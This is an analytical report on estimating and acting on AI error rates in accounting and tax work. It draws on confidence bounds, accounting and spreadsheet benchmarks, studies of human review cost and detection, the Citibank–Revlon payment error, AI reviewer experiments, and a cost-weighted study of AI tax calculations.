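If errors are independent, an AI that reads 99% of fields correctly will get every field right in about 60% of 50-field documents (0.99^50). For 99% of these documents to be entirely correct, the AI can misread no more than about one field in 5,000.

Errors are rarely independent in practice, because a bad scan spoils many fields at once. If the AI reads 99% of fields correctly and each document has 50 fields, anywhere from 50% to 99% of documents could be free of errors. The share is 99% if the AI misreads every field in the documents it gets wrong, and 50% if it never makes more than one error in the same document. The only way to find the actual share is to count the documents without errors.

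When documents differ in length, the error rate depends on how it is calculated. Lonkar distinguishes a rate that pools all fields from an average of each document's own rate. In an illustrative batch, 99 invoices with ten fields each have no errors, and one statement with 1,000 fields has 100 wrong. The pooled error rate is 5%, the average of the document rates is 0.1%, and the share of documents with an error is 1%. All three are correct, but if a reviewer charges per document, the break-even formula needs the 1%, together with the average loss from a document that contains errors.

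### What a clean sample proves

Finding no errors in a sample doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent outputs are all right is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with a clean sample is the p at which this chance has fallen to some small value α, usually 5%. That gives an exact upper bound:

> upper bound = 1 − α^(1/n)

With α at 5%, the bound holds with 95% confidence:

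| Outputs checked, all correct | The error rate could still be as high as |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 352 | 0.85% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

To show that an AI's error rate is tolerable, an organisation needs a run of error-free outputs roughly equal to 3 divided by the highest error rate it will accept. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile below an error rate of 0.85%, and it takes 352 error-free drafts to show that the AI's rate is that low. Lonkar calculates that a policy tolerating one error in a thousand requires 2,995 error-free outputs. Even if GLM 5.2 had made no mistakes on Kurkiewicz's 59 transactions, its error rate could still have been 5% per transaction.

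If the sample contains one error, the true rate may still be below 0.85%, but the organisation has to enlarge the sample to about 560 drafts to show it. It can't discard the bad batch and keep drawing new ones until it gets 352 clean drafts in a row, because it will eventually get them by luck.

Checking 352 drafts at the illustrative $40 each costs about $14,000. The accountancy practice with the landlords' returns needs to check far fewer. Its break-even error rate was 7.5%, and 39 drafts without an error are enough to show that the AI is below that. Gathering this evidence costs more when an error is more expensive relative to a review, and organisations most want the evidence when an error would be a disaster.

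An organisation needs even more clean items if it has several critical fields to test. If it tests ten of them separately at 95% confidence, it can't be 95% confident about all ten together. Lonkar suggests dividing the 5% risk of a wrong conclusion among the tests. At half a percent each, showing that a field has no more than one error in a thousand takes about 5,300 clean items instead of 2,995.

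### Invoices that fail together

The bound assumes that each output is an independent trial. Lonkar warns that invoices with one supplier's template, or pages from one bank statement, may not be independent. If the AI can read a supplier's layout once, it can probably read it every time, so 352 error-free invoices from that supplier are close to a single trial. For n = 1, the formula gives an upper bound of 95% on the error rate.

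Suppose the 352 invoices come from 44 suppliers, eight from each. If the AI gets all or none of a supplier's invoices right, n is 44 and the bound is 6.6% instead of 0.85%. Most real samples fall between those figures. It is safer to draw suppliers at random first, take one or two invoices from each, and weight the results by how many invoices each supplier sends.

Model versions raise the same problem. A thousand outputs from one version count as a thousand trials when estimating that version's error rate, but as only one when predicting the next version's. The old bound on the error rate therefore no longer holds after an update.

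The old evidence still has some value, because the documents and instructions haven't changed and the new version probably behaves much like the old one. The organisation already has the right answers for the old sample, so it can run the new version on it and see straight away whether something that used to work has broken. It also needs a fresh random sample, partly because its staff may have adjusted the instructions until the AI got the old sample right.

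### APEX-Accounting

An organisation that hasn't yet measured its AI's error rate can look at public benchmarks. The most detailed one for bookkeeping is probably APEX-Accounting, which Benchek and colleagues published in July 2026. Most of them work at Mercor, which sells expert-written training data for AI models, and the rest work at Ramp, which has its own accounting agent. Mercor therefore has some commercial interest in tasks that current models fail.

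Forty-two accounting experts, with a median of 11 years' experience, built ten fictional companies frozen at a month-end and wrote 160 tasks about them. The AI gets a short request and has to find the relevant files itself, seven or eight on average. Tasks include reconciling two records, posting invoices, explaining a gap between budget and actual spending, and working out accruals. Each task has about 14 pass-or-fail criteria, and another AI model marks the answers. Nine models each attempted every task eight times.

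| Measure | Best result | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria met, average of three runs | 56.4% | Claude Fable 5 |
| Tasks fully right in at least one of eight attempts | 21.5% | Muse Spark 1.1 |
| Tasks fully right in all eight attempts | 2.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol |

On 93 of the 160 tasks, no model produced a fully correct solution in any run. The unit of measurement matters as much here as it does with invoices, because models that met half the criteria got few tasks entirely right. The gap between the last two rows also shows that a model can solve a task once and fail it on the next attempt, so one successful trial before a purchase is weak evidence of reliability.

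In one published example, Muse Spark 1.1 had to reconcile the costs a law firm had advanced to its clients. It confirmed that the ledger and the accounts agreed, found $2,950 of mislabelled items and concluded that the accounts needed no adjustment. It missed $23,500 of fees for contract lawyers that the firm had wrongly booked as an expense instead of an asset. The model met 11 of the 24 criteria. A reviewer who only checked that the two balances matched would have approved the answer.

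These scores are not error rates for ordinary bookkeeping, because Benchek and colleagues deliberately kept material on which three earlier models had scored badly and left out any task that would require the AI to ask a person a question. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) shows how much the choice of task matters. Barton, also at Mercor, gave simplified versions of four tasks to 12 licensed accountants with an average of five and a half years' experience. The accountants averaged about 37%, roughly what the task writers had predicted for juniors, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 attempts.

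Within three months, Mercor published both a best score of 56% and a perfect score. The perfect score is weak evidence of a low error rate because it came from twenty attempts at only four tasks. Even if those four were a random sample of accounting work, the result would be consistent with an error rate as high as 53%. With twenty different tasks, that figure would still be 14%. Barton doesn't conclude that accountants are replaceable, because the tasks tested close attention to files and instructions and left out work such as talking to clients.

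Scores have risen since July. In November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Gemini 4 Argon first at 71.5%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4%. Each score has a margin of nearly five points either way, so the order of the three means little. The July score of 56.4% isn't directly comparable, because the benchmark now has 100 tasks instead of 160 and averages four runs instead of three, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*. Even the best models still complete only a small share of tasks in full on the first try.

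The AI judge in the July study agreed with the experts 97.1% of the time, which is accurate enough to rank models that miss half the criteria. It would be a poor way to measure the error rate of an AI that is wrong 1% of the time. The judge rejected about 2.6% of the answers that experts had passed, so on 1,000 outputs with ten real errors it would raise about 25 false alarms. A person would have to check every output it flagged before anyone could quote an error rate.

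### MBABench and financial spreadsheets

Yen and colleagues, mostly at Columbia Business School, published the first MBABench in May 2026. They asked more than 18 AI agents to build whole financial spreadsheets, using problems from modelling competitions and a training course. Performance fell sharply as the problems got harder. The models may have been trained on some of these problems, which is a weakness of the design.

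*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, October 2026) introduces MBABench-2.0, for which finance experts wrote 101 new tasks. The hardest task would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. The team comes from Columbia, ESB Business School in Reutlingen and the company TensorBlock, and had support from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Laude Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic also make most of the leading models in the test.

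To pass a task, an agent must answer every numerical question correctly and break very few of up to 125 other rules about clear, reusable spreadsheets. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex tool, passed 16% of the tasks. Poeltl and colleagues also report an average score, but a finance department considering buying such an agent can safely ignore it, because an agent that handed back the starting file unchanged would score around 50%.

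Many of the failures concern presentation and reuse, so the share of tasks with all the numbers right comes closer to measuring how often the AI is wrong. The top agent got all the numbers right on 59% of tasks of medium difficulty or above, and on 45% of the hardest group. Software checked the answers against the solutions, so these figures don't depend on an AI judge. The AI judge used for the other rules missed about 11% of real violations when experts checked it, so the 16% is more likely too high than too low.

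Poeltl and colleagues also went through every attempt with a wrong number and sorted the causes:

| Cause of the wrong number | Share of failed attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Misread the instructions | 44% |
| Poor professional judgement | 28% |
| Blank answers or broken files | 15% |
| Built the calculation wrongly | 11% |
| Let an implausible result pass | 2% |

One agent paid staff a full month's salary twice a month. Another compared a gross profit that included other income with a budget figure that excluded it. Misreading and poor judgement caused 85% of failures among the Claude and GPT agents and 52% among the weaker agents. In a smaller sample, Benchek and colleagues similarly found that their three best models usually found the right documents but reasoned badly about them. None of the 74 failures they classified came from problems with the software tools.

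An AI that checks another AI's work may make the same mistake. On one task, seven agents reported the balance of a company's share capital, 933.6 million, when the question asked for the cash movement, 26.4 million. Two models that misread an instruction in the same way will agree with each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement between two people who worked separately. The checks an agent builds into its own work can be weaker still. In one workbook, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years and then tested whether it lay between the lowest and highest of those years, a test that an average always passes.

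The same model also had very different pass rates depending on the product it ran in, although the share of tasks with correct numbers changed much less. Benchek and colleagues compared two such set-ups for accounting and found an average difference of 1.2 percentage points, but Grok 4.5 gained 7.5 points. An organisation that moves its model to another product should treat the move as an update and measure again.

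### Putting a benchmark score into the formula

Subtracting a benchmark score from 100% does not give an estimate of the error rate on a company's own invoices. Mercor's November score of 71.5% would give an error rate of 28.5%, and the $40 review from the earlier example would then prevent $456 of losses per output, whereas with Barton's perfect score it would prevent nothing. Both scores come from one company's accounting tasks in the same autumn.

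APEX-Accounting also gives each criterion the same weight, whether the mistake would cost $5 or $50,000. Its tasks tend to be tidier than real work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, looked at three similar benchmarks for the research group Epoch AI and concluded that their tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could do a whole job. Real bookkeeping could be easier than the benchmark, because no one selected the work to be difficult for AI, or harder, because much of the necessary information may be scattered across people's emails.

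A benchmark can narrow down which models are worth testing, but the ranking depends on the work. Gemini 4 Argon led in accounting in November, while Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on 19 November, with 69.5%, on Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, which tests financial analysts' research tasks. How quickly scores change also hints at how soon an organisation should repeat its own audit.

Both benchmarks are probably most useful for their lists of mistakes. Blank cells and broken formulas are easy to find, and software can find most of them. When the AI misreads an instruction, the spreadsheet still adds up, and a reviewer has to check it against the original request to notice the error. If the strongest models now fail mostly by misreading instructions, an organisation that upgrades may have fewer errors per hundred outputs, but its reviewers may catch a smaller share of them.

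## What human review costs and how many errors it catches

The break-even formula also requires the cost of a review and its detection rate. An organisation can measure most of the cost by timing its reviews. The detection rate is harder to measure because nobody keeps a record of the errors that reviewers miss.

### Review as a share of the work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested AI models on 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations. Experts reported that a task took them 404 minutes on average, which would cost $361 at median wages. Experts took an average of 109 minutes, or $86, to assess an AI's version of a task, according to OpenAI's monitoring software.

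The researchers then worked out how much time an expert would save by trying the AI first. The expert gets a draft, reviews it and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task by hand. The expected time is

> AI's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × time by hand

The win rate is how often the graders preferred the AI's work to a professional's. GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 4.5 minutes per task and had a win rate of 39%. If an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing one draft, then 404 minutes doing the task by hand when the draft isn't good enough, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. That is 1.12 times faster than working by hand. If the expert instead keeps requesting and reviewing new drafts until one is good enough, a task takes 2.6 attempts and 291 minutes on average, which is 1.39 times faster than working by hand.

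With a worse model, the expert loses time. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, and trying it once slowed the expert to 0.87 times the speed of working by hand. At these review times, a model has to win about 28% of the time before trying it saves time, because drafting and review take 113.5 minutes, which is 28% of the 404 minutes the task takes by hand.

Lijo points out that the result depends heavily on the assumption that the expert redoes every rejected draft from scratch. If rejected drafts took no time to fix, the average task would take 113.5 minutes, 3.56 times faster than by hand. So GPT-5's speedup in this workflow is between 1.12 and 3.56 times.

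OpenAI's follow-up suggests a figure near the middle. When other experts reviewed the losing drafts, they rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If the expert redid only those and used the rest as they were, the average task would take about 185 minutes, or 2.2 times faster.

A better model can't raise the 3.56 ceiling, which already assumes that no draft needs any work. Today's models would win more often than GPT-5 did, but anyone who reviews every output for 109 minutes still spends more than a quarter of the time the task used to take. Halving the review time would raise the ceiling to 6.8. When OpenAI announced GDPval, it described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure counts only the model's time.

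The 109 minutes is only a rough estimate of review time in a company, because the experts were grading, so they compared rival versions and wrote down their reasons. The calculation leaves out the review a professional's own work would normally get, which makes the AI look worse. But it makes the AI look better by assuming that a reviewer always recognises a bad draft, even though two graders agreed only 71% of the time.

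Patwardhan and colleagues also say their calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts as catastrophic, which is just under 2% of all its drafts. If a catastrophic draft cost more than about $4,700, an $86 review that caught every one would pay for itself by preventing those losses alone.

### Showing reviewers where to look

Some financial reviews are far shorter. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes a US state where experienced caseworkers check applications for food benefits before the state pays the benefits. The caseworkers spent under five minutes per case when they checked only income, and a broader check took about 7.5 minutes in timing exercises.

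Chohlas-Wood's own results come from a simulation, which illustrates how much review time is spent on files without errors. Chohlas-Wood assumes that a general check of one part of a file takes ten minutes and corrects the errors there half the time. Following up a specific discrepancy an AI has flagged takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time. Chohlas-Wood also assumes that 80% of flags are real, so correcting an error takes 7.8 minutes of review on average. Without flags, it takes 20 minutes if every part the reviewer opens contains an error, but 200 minutes if only one in ten does.

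None of those percentages was measured, and an AI can't flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a smaller gain that was measured in an experiment. People checked whether court claims over debts met the legal requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who hasn't responded. With an AI assistant, they spent over 25% less time on each requirement, and their accuracy rose by 6.0%.

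An organisation that wants its own figures should time its reviewers rather than rely on their estimates, which may be badly wrong. Lijo notes that programmers in one experiment thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, an error of about 40 percentage points.

### Accountants who use AI

Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT studied accountants' use of AI software. According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, they surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and midsize firms. Accountants who used AI finished the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner, which cut a process of about 21.6 days by 35%, according to the blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025). They also spent less time on data entry and more on clients and quality assurance, so some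 of the time saved went into checking.

The software may not account for all 7.5 days, because the firms chose whether to use it. Choi and Xie acknowledge this in *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), the registration for their planned experiment. Firms with tidy records and a fast close may also be more likely to buy AI early. The surveys date from November 2024 and March 2025, and several generations of models have come out since. Only about 10% of the accountants were using AI in their daily work.

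The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on speed. AI users sorted transactions into 12% more accounts, which makes the books more detailed but not necessarily more accurate. For example, a laptop could be wrongly booked to a new account for camera equipment.

Choi and Xie also found that experience affects how people review. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, reports that senior accountants step in when the software's confidence drops, while junior staff are more likely to accept its output even when it comes with a warning. According to MIT Sloan, accountants in general tended to follow the AI's suggestions on uncertain transactions. A low confidence score therefore does little to raise the detection rate if the reviewer doesn't know what the right answer would look like.

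In a pilot experiment, Choi and Xie randomly gave some participants AI help with categorising transactions. Those participants worked faster and more accurately than the others, and the random assignment means self-selection can't explain the difference. But the gain in accuracy doesn't show that they caught the AI's errors. Suppose, for illustration, that people categorise 85% of transactions correctly on their own and the AI gets 95% right. If they accept everything it suggests, their accuracy rises by ten percentage points even though they catch none of its errors.

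### Planted errors and rare errors

To measure what share of errors reviewers catch, researchers need to know where the errors are, so they usually plant them. In a 1999 experiment, Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii asked students to inspect a spreadsheet with planted errors. Students working alone found 63% of them, and groups of three found 83%.

If three people each find 63% of errors and miss errors independently of one another, together they should find 95% (1 − 0.37³). Panko's groups fell well short of that, probably because some errors are hard for everyone to find. Extra reviewers are poor value at ordinary error rates. In the earlier example of a $40 review and a $2,000 loss, two more reviewers would cost $80 and raise the detection rate by 20 points, so they would pay for themselves only if more than 20% of outputs were wrong.

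Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improves. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Searching a picture isn't much like reading a tax return, but if accountants behave the same way, a detection rate measured when the AI made many errors will be too high once it makes few. At an error rate of 1%, a $40 review breaks even when an error costs $4,300 if reviewers catch 93% of errors, and $5,700 if they catch 70%.

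An organisation can estimate how many errors its reviewers catch by planting errors in the review queue, as long as it removes them before filing or paying anything. Lijo warns that planted errors can make detection look better than it is. The organisation can also have two people review the same outputs separately and compare their lists. Suppose Ann finds 30 errors, Ben finds 24, and 20 are on both lists. Ann found 20 of Ben's 24 errors, so her estimated detection rate is 83%. Ben found 20 of Ann's 30, so his is 67%. These estimates are probably too high as well, because people tend to miss the same errors, and an error they both miss is on neither list.

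### Half a million bookkeeping reviews

Review logs cover far more work than any experiment, but they don't record which outputs were right. *Knowing What You Know* (Sinha and Pandey, 2026) analysed 541,621 reviews by 483 bookkeepers between December 2025 and June 2026. Sinha and Pandey both work for Docyt, which runs the AI accounting system being reviewed. The bookkeepers confirmed 71% of the AI's suggestions and changed 29%. The 29% includes any correct suggestions they changed and leaves out the errors they missed, so it isn't an error rate.

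Sinha and Pandey count a correction as good if no other reviewer later overturned it. They looked at bookkeepers who rarely revised their own decisions, treating each bookkeeper's work for each client as a separate case. In 1,211 cases, 99.2% of the corrections were good by this measure, compared with only 5.2% in another 577 cases. The bookkeepers in the second group were faster and revised their own decisions even less often than those in the first, so a manager who rewarded speed and decisiveness would have preferred them.

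The gap is less dramatic than it looks, because Sinha and Pandey sorted the cases by survival, with a cut-off at 85%, so the groups had to differ. They also report that at least 98.5% of corrections survived at every length of service. Both results can be true only if the low-survival group made no more than about 2% of the corrections. A correction that nobody looks at again also counts as a success, which inflates the survival rate for every group.

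Corrections survived at an equally high rate in a bookkeeper's first week with a client and after the sixteenth. This does not necessarily contradict Choi and Xie's finding that experience matters, because Sinha and Pandey measure time on one client's books, so an accountant with twenty years' experience counts as a beginner with each new client. They also measure whether corrections hold up, while Choi and Xie looked at whether people intervene at all. A junior who approves nearly everything and corrects only obvious mistakes would have a very high survival rate.

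### A payment that three people approved

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon. Instead, it wired them almost $900 million, nearly all of it the bank's own money. According to Judge Jesse Furman's 2021 court decision, Citibank's loan software could make this interest payment only if staff entered it as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and then diverted the principal to an internal account. Staff had to fill in three fields to divert the principal, but they filled in only one.

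A contractor's employee in India entered the payment, a colleague checked it, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. All three believed that one field was enough. Citibank noticed the mistake the next day and asked for the money back, but some lenders kept about $500 million. Furman ruled that they were entitled to it, and an appeals court reversed his decision in September 2022.

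Citibank was using ordinary banking software, not AI, but an organisation that has two or three people approve an AI's output could have the same problem. If three reviewers each independently missed 37% of errors, only 5% would get past all of them. At Citibank, all three reviewers missed the error because they shared a false belief about the software. A fourth reviewer with the same training would have approved the payment too. Someone who knew nothing about the software could have caught the error by comparing the amount being sent with the $7.8 million due.

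### Reviewers who reject good advice

*Automation bias* means accepting the AI's output too readily. The opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, means rejecting sound advice because it came from a machine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) cites research on auditors that makes aversion a plausible problem in accounting too. In one of those studies (Commerford et al., 2022), auditors who received evidence contradicting a client's estimate proposed smaller adjustments when the evidence came from their firm's AI than when it came from a human specialist.

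In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested a cheap remedy, which is to tell reviewers only whether an AI's score is above a threshold. They asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to decide whether to approve simplified versions of real loan applications, and paid them ten cents for each correct decision. Approving was correct if the borrower had repaid the loan. They randomly assigned the participants to five groups. One group saw only the application, and another also saw an AI's score for the borrower. The other three groups learned only whether the score was above 30%, 50% or 70%, with a different threshold for each group.

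Participants with the 50% threshold made the most accurate decisions, scoring 4 percentage points higher than those who saw the full score and 6 points higher than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than the full-score group.

People do better with less information because they are less likely to override the AI in borderline cases. Suppose the AI gives a borrower a 55% chance of repaying. The score favors approval, but a loan officer who distrusts the AI or dislikes something in the application may turn the borrower down. If the screen shows only that the score is above 50%, the officer can't tell this borrower from one with a 95% chance, and is more likely to approve. The threshold has to be where someone relying on the AI alone would switch from refusing to approving, which was 50% in this experiment.

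The 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap between the full-score group and the best possible decisions, so the whole gap was about 10 points and even the best group fell about 6 points short. In this experiment, the applications contained nothing useful that the AI's score didn't already reflect, so following the AI was the best possible decision. A lender that accepted every AI recommendation would have done better than any of the five groups.

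In many reviews, though, the reviewer knows something the software doesn't. For example, the landlord's accountant may remember the architect's invoice. The experiment also measured loan decisions, not how well people find mistakes in finished work, so it doesn't provide a detection rate. It does show that reviewers can make good AI output worse, which the break-even formula counts as wrong changes to correct outputs.

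In the loan experiment, participants with less industry experience did worse without AI and gained more from it. In Choi and Xie's study, the experienced accountants gained more. These results are compatible because deferring to the AI was always the right policy in the loan experiment, while accountants also have to recognise when the AI is wrong.

### AI as the reviewer

If human review is too expensive, an organisation can have a second AI check the first. Lijo tested this with briefs on the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all. The correct figures came from reports the companies filed after the models' training data ended. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter or another company's figure.

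The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours (600 minutes). Checking every figure took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so a full check saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong (27 ÷ 600). When Lijo limited the number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32% of errors with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

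Lijo then let the reviewer choose how much to check. When told the true error rate, it almost always looked up either everything or nothing, switching between them near the 4.5% break-even. But when 30% of drafts were wrong and Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it made no lookups on 29 of 40 drafts. Wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Under the time values set in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but led to missed errors worth 135 minutes.

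The reviewer missed these errors only because it didn't look up the lines that exposed them. Whenever it did, it corrected the figure. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% as unverified and then checked nothing. An organisation that uses an AI reviewer should therefore decide for itself how much the reviewer checks, or at least make sure any error rate in the instructions comes from a recent audit.

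Lijo also compared having the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 draft a brief for Sonnet to review with having Sonnet do the whole job alone. Neither method let an error through in 20 briefs. Sonnet checked every line of Haiku's drafts and changed nothing, because they were already clean. Compared with Sonnet working by itself, the two-model method was 2.2 times as expensive and needed 3.2 times as much time. Across the whole study, Haiku wrote 140 drafts without an error of its own, and at these prices 67 clean drafts would have justified dropping the review.

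The experiment was small, with 540 AI sessions that would have cost $9.27 at list prices, and it tested only one reviewer model. Lijo planted every error the reviewer faced, and the reviewer could expose any of them by looking up the right line. A lookup may not expose a misread instruction, which was the most common cause of wrong numbers in MBABench-2.0.

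## Tax returns: penalties, overpayments and the price of an expert

The loss per error is easier to estimate for tax returns than for most financial work, because the law sets penalties for some mistakes. The figures below come from the United States, the country covered by the fullest published calculation of what an AI's tax errors would cost.

### What the taxpayer loses

If a return shows too much tax, the taxpayer loses the excess unless somebody notices in time to claim it back. If it shows too little, the error costs only the interest on the missing tax and sometimes a penalty.

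*Accuracy-related penalty*, a guidance page from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS, the US tax authority), describes two common penalties for individuals, each 20% of the underpaid tax it applies to. One is for a *substantial understatement*, which means the return understates the correct tax by more than 10% or $5,000, whichever is greater. The other is for negligence or disregard of the rules and has no minimum size. The current edition of the IRS penalty handbook, *Return-Related Penalties* (2026), which took effect in June, also includes the substantial understatement penalty.

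Suppose, for illustration, that a taxpayer should pay $20,000:

| Tax on the return | Mistake | Cost to the taxpayer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $12,000 | $8,000 too little | $1,600 penalty, plus interest |
| $16,000 | $4,000 too little | Interest, but no penalty for substantial understatement |
| $24,000 | $4,000 too much | $4,000, unless the taxpayer claims it back |

The overpayment costs more than an underpayment twice its size.

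For people who claim the qualified business income deduction, which many small-business owners use, the 10% test becomes a 5% test. This matters only when the correct tax is above $50,000. For example, on a bill of $80,000, the threshold is normally $8,000, so a shortfall of $6,000 brings no penalty. With the deduction, the threshold falls to $5,000 and the same shortfall brings a penalty of $1,200.

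Filing an AI draft without reviewing it could also lead to the negligence penalty. The IRS's examples of possible negligence include failing to check a deduction that "seems too good to be true", and someone who files a draft unread hasn't checked any of its deductions. The IRS can reduce or remove some penalties if the taxpayer acted in good faith and had reasonable cause.

Not every error leads to a penalty. According to H&R Block's *Accuracy Penalty*, the IRS charges most of these penalties through audits and CP2000 notices, letters about returns that don't match what employers and banks reported. The expected penalty is therefore 20% of the shortfall multiplied by the chance that the IRS finds it.

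### What the preparer loses

A paid preparer can face a separate penalty when a return understates the tax because of an unreasonable position. Under the U.S. Code's *Understatement of taxpayer's liability by tax return preparer*, the preparer must have known of the position or "reasonably should have known" of it. The IRS's *Tax preparer penalties* puts the penalty at $1,000 or half of what the preparer earned from the return, whichever is greater. A preparer who charges $400 would owe $1,000, and the penalty exceeds $1,000 only when the fee is above $2,000. For wilful or reckless conduct, the penalty is the greater of $5,000 and 75% of the preparer's income from the return, according to TaxBuzz's *Willful or reckless conduct*.

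These rules don't mention AI, and a preparer can't blame the software. In June 2026, the IRS office that oversees tax practitioners issued an alert about AI. The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners* reports that the existing duties of due diligence, competence and confidentiality are unchanged. Thomson Reuters' *IRS Office of Professional Responsibility issues guidelines on AI use* adds that practitioners remain fully responsible for the accuracy of their work and for charging reasonable fees. A practice that still bills three hours for a draft the software wrote in a minute could have trouble justifying its fee.

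In an illustrative case, an $8,000 understatement leads to a $1,600 penalty for the client and a $1,000 penalty for the preparer. A review costs $100 and catches 80% of such errors. If the IRS charges both penalties every time, review breaks even when 4.8% of returns contain such an error. If the IRS finds only one error in ten, the break-even rate is 48%, so review would almost never save money. The preparer may not rely on the 48% figure, because the duty of due diligence still applies when audits are rare.

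### A hundred cases with a price on each mistake

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, applied prices like these to AI output. They used 100 invented cases from a dataset called SARA, each of which describes a household's circumstances and asks how much tax somebody owes. An answer was correct if it matched the true figure to the nearest dollar. Otherwise it had a cost:

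| Outcome | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Tax overstated | The whole amount overstated |
| Tax understated by more than $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax, whichever is greater | 20% of the shortfall |
| Tax understated by less than that | $0 |
| Case deferred to a person | $270 |

The $270 is the IRS's estimate of what the average American spends on filing a return. The average over all 100 cases is the break-even fee for a company that pays for its own mistakes and for the expert who takes the deferred cases. Jurayj and colleagues leave out the cost of running the models, which was under $1 per case.

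They tested three ways of using a model. In *direct calculation*, the model reads the law and the facts and works out the tax itself. In the second method, the model translates the law and the facts into a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules, and a computer runs the program. If the program fails or takes more than ten seconds, the case goes to a person. In the third method, people have already translated the law into Prolog, and the model translates only the facts, with five similar solved cases as examples.

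The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores say little about today's systems. The relation between scores and costs is more interesting:

| System | Right | Wrong | Deferred | Average cost per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person does every case | – | – | 100 | $270 |
| Llama 3.3 (reasoning version), writes the whole program | 2 | 1 | 97 | $266 |
| GPT-5, direct calculation | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
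| GPT-4.1, direct calculation | 48 | 52 | 0 | $533 |
| o3, direct calculation | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3, writes the whole program | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| GPT-4.1, translates only the facts | 87 | 8 | 5 | $248 |
| GPT-5, translates only the facts | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |

GPT-5 calculated the tax correctly in 76 cases but still cost more than sending every case to a person. A version of Llama that got two cases right cost less than GPT-5 because it referred nearly all the others to a person. In the last two rows, GPT-4.1 got one more case right than GPT-5 and cost about 16 times as much.

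The size of the errors explains most of this. Each wrong answer from o3 cost about $14,600 on average when it calculated directly, but only $136 when it wrote a program. The model, the cases and the prices were the same. A company therefore can't apply the loss per error it measured with one tool to another tool, even for the same returns.

### What a second run buys

Jurayj and colleagues also tried a cheap check, which was to run the model twice and accept the answer only if both runs agreed. Otherwise the case went to a person. Their results make it possible to separate what this check costs from what it saves. The split below is arithmetic from their table, with each deferral at $270, for the method in which the model translates only the facts:

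| Model | Runs | Wrong | Deferred | Deferral cost per case | Error cost per case | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | One | 8 | 5 | $13.50 | $234.49 | $247.99 |
| GPT-4.1 | Two that agree | 5 | 14 | $37.80 | $2.28 | $40.08 |
| GPT-5 | One | 9 | 5 | $13.50 | $2.28 | $15.78 |
| GPT-5 | Two that agree | 6 | 10 | $27.00 | $2.28 | $29.28 |

For GPT-4.1, the second run added $24.30 per case in deferrals and cut the cost of errors by about $232. It would have been worthwhile even if an expert had charged $2,500 per return. For GPT-5, the second run added $13.50 and didn't reduce the cost of errors, so it wouldn't have been worthwhile whatever the expert charged. The number of wrong answers fell by three for both models, but under the formula the three errors removed for GPT-4.1 had cost about $23,000 in total, while those removed for GPT-5 had cost nothing.

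The paper's discussion attributes the best result, $15.78, to the system that requires two agreeing runs, but the results table lists it under a single run. The table must be right, because the ten deferrals alone cost $27 per case in the two-run version.

Two runs of the same method can also produce the same wrong answer. When o3 calculated directly, a second direct run cut its error cost only from $6,432 to $3,359 per case. When the second run had to write a program instead, the error cost fell to $13. For GPT-5, the error cost was $170 after two direct runs and $9 after one of each. But mixing methods sent 38 of o3's cases and 48 of GPT-5's to a person.

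### Testing the cost formula

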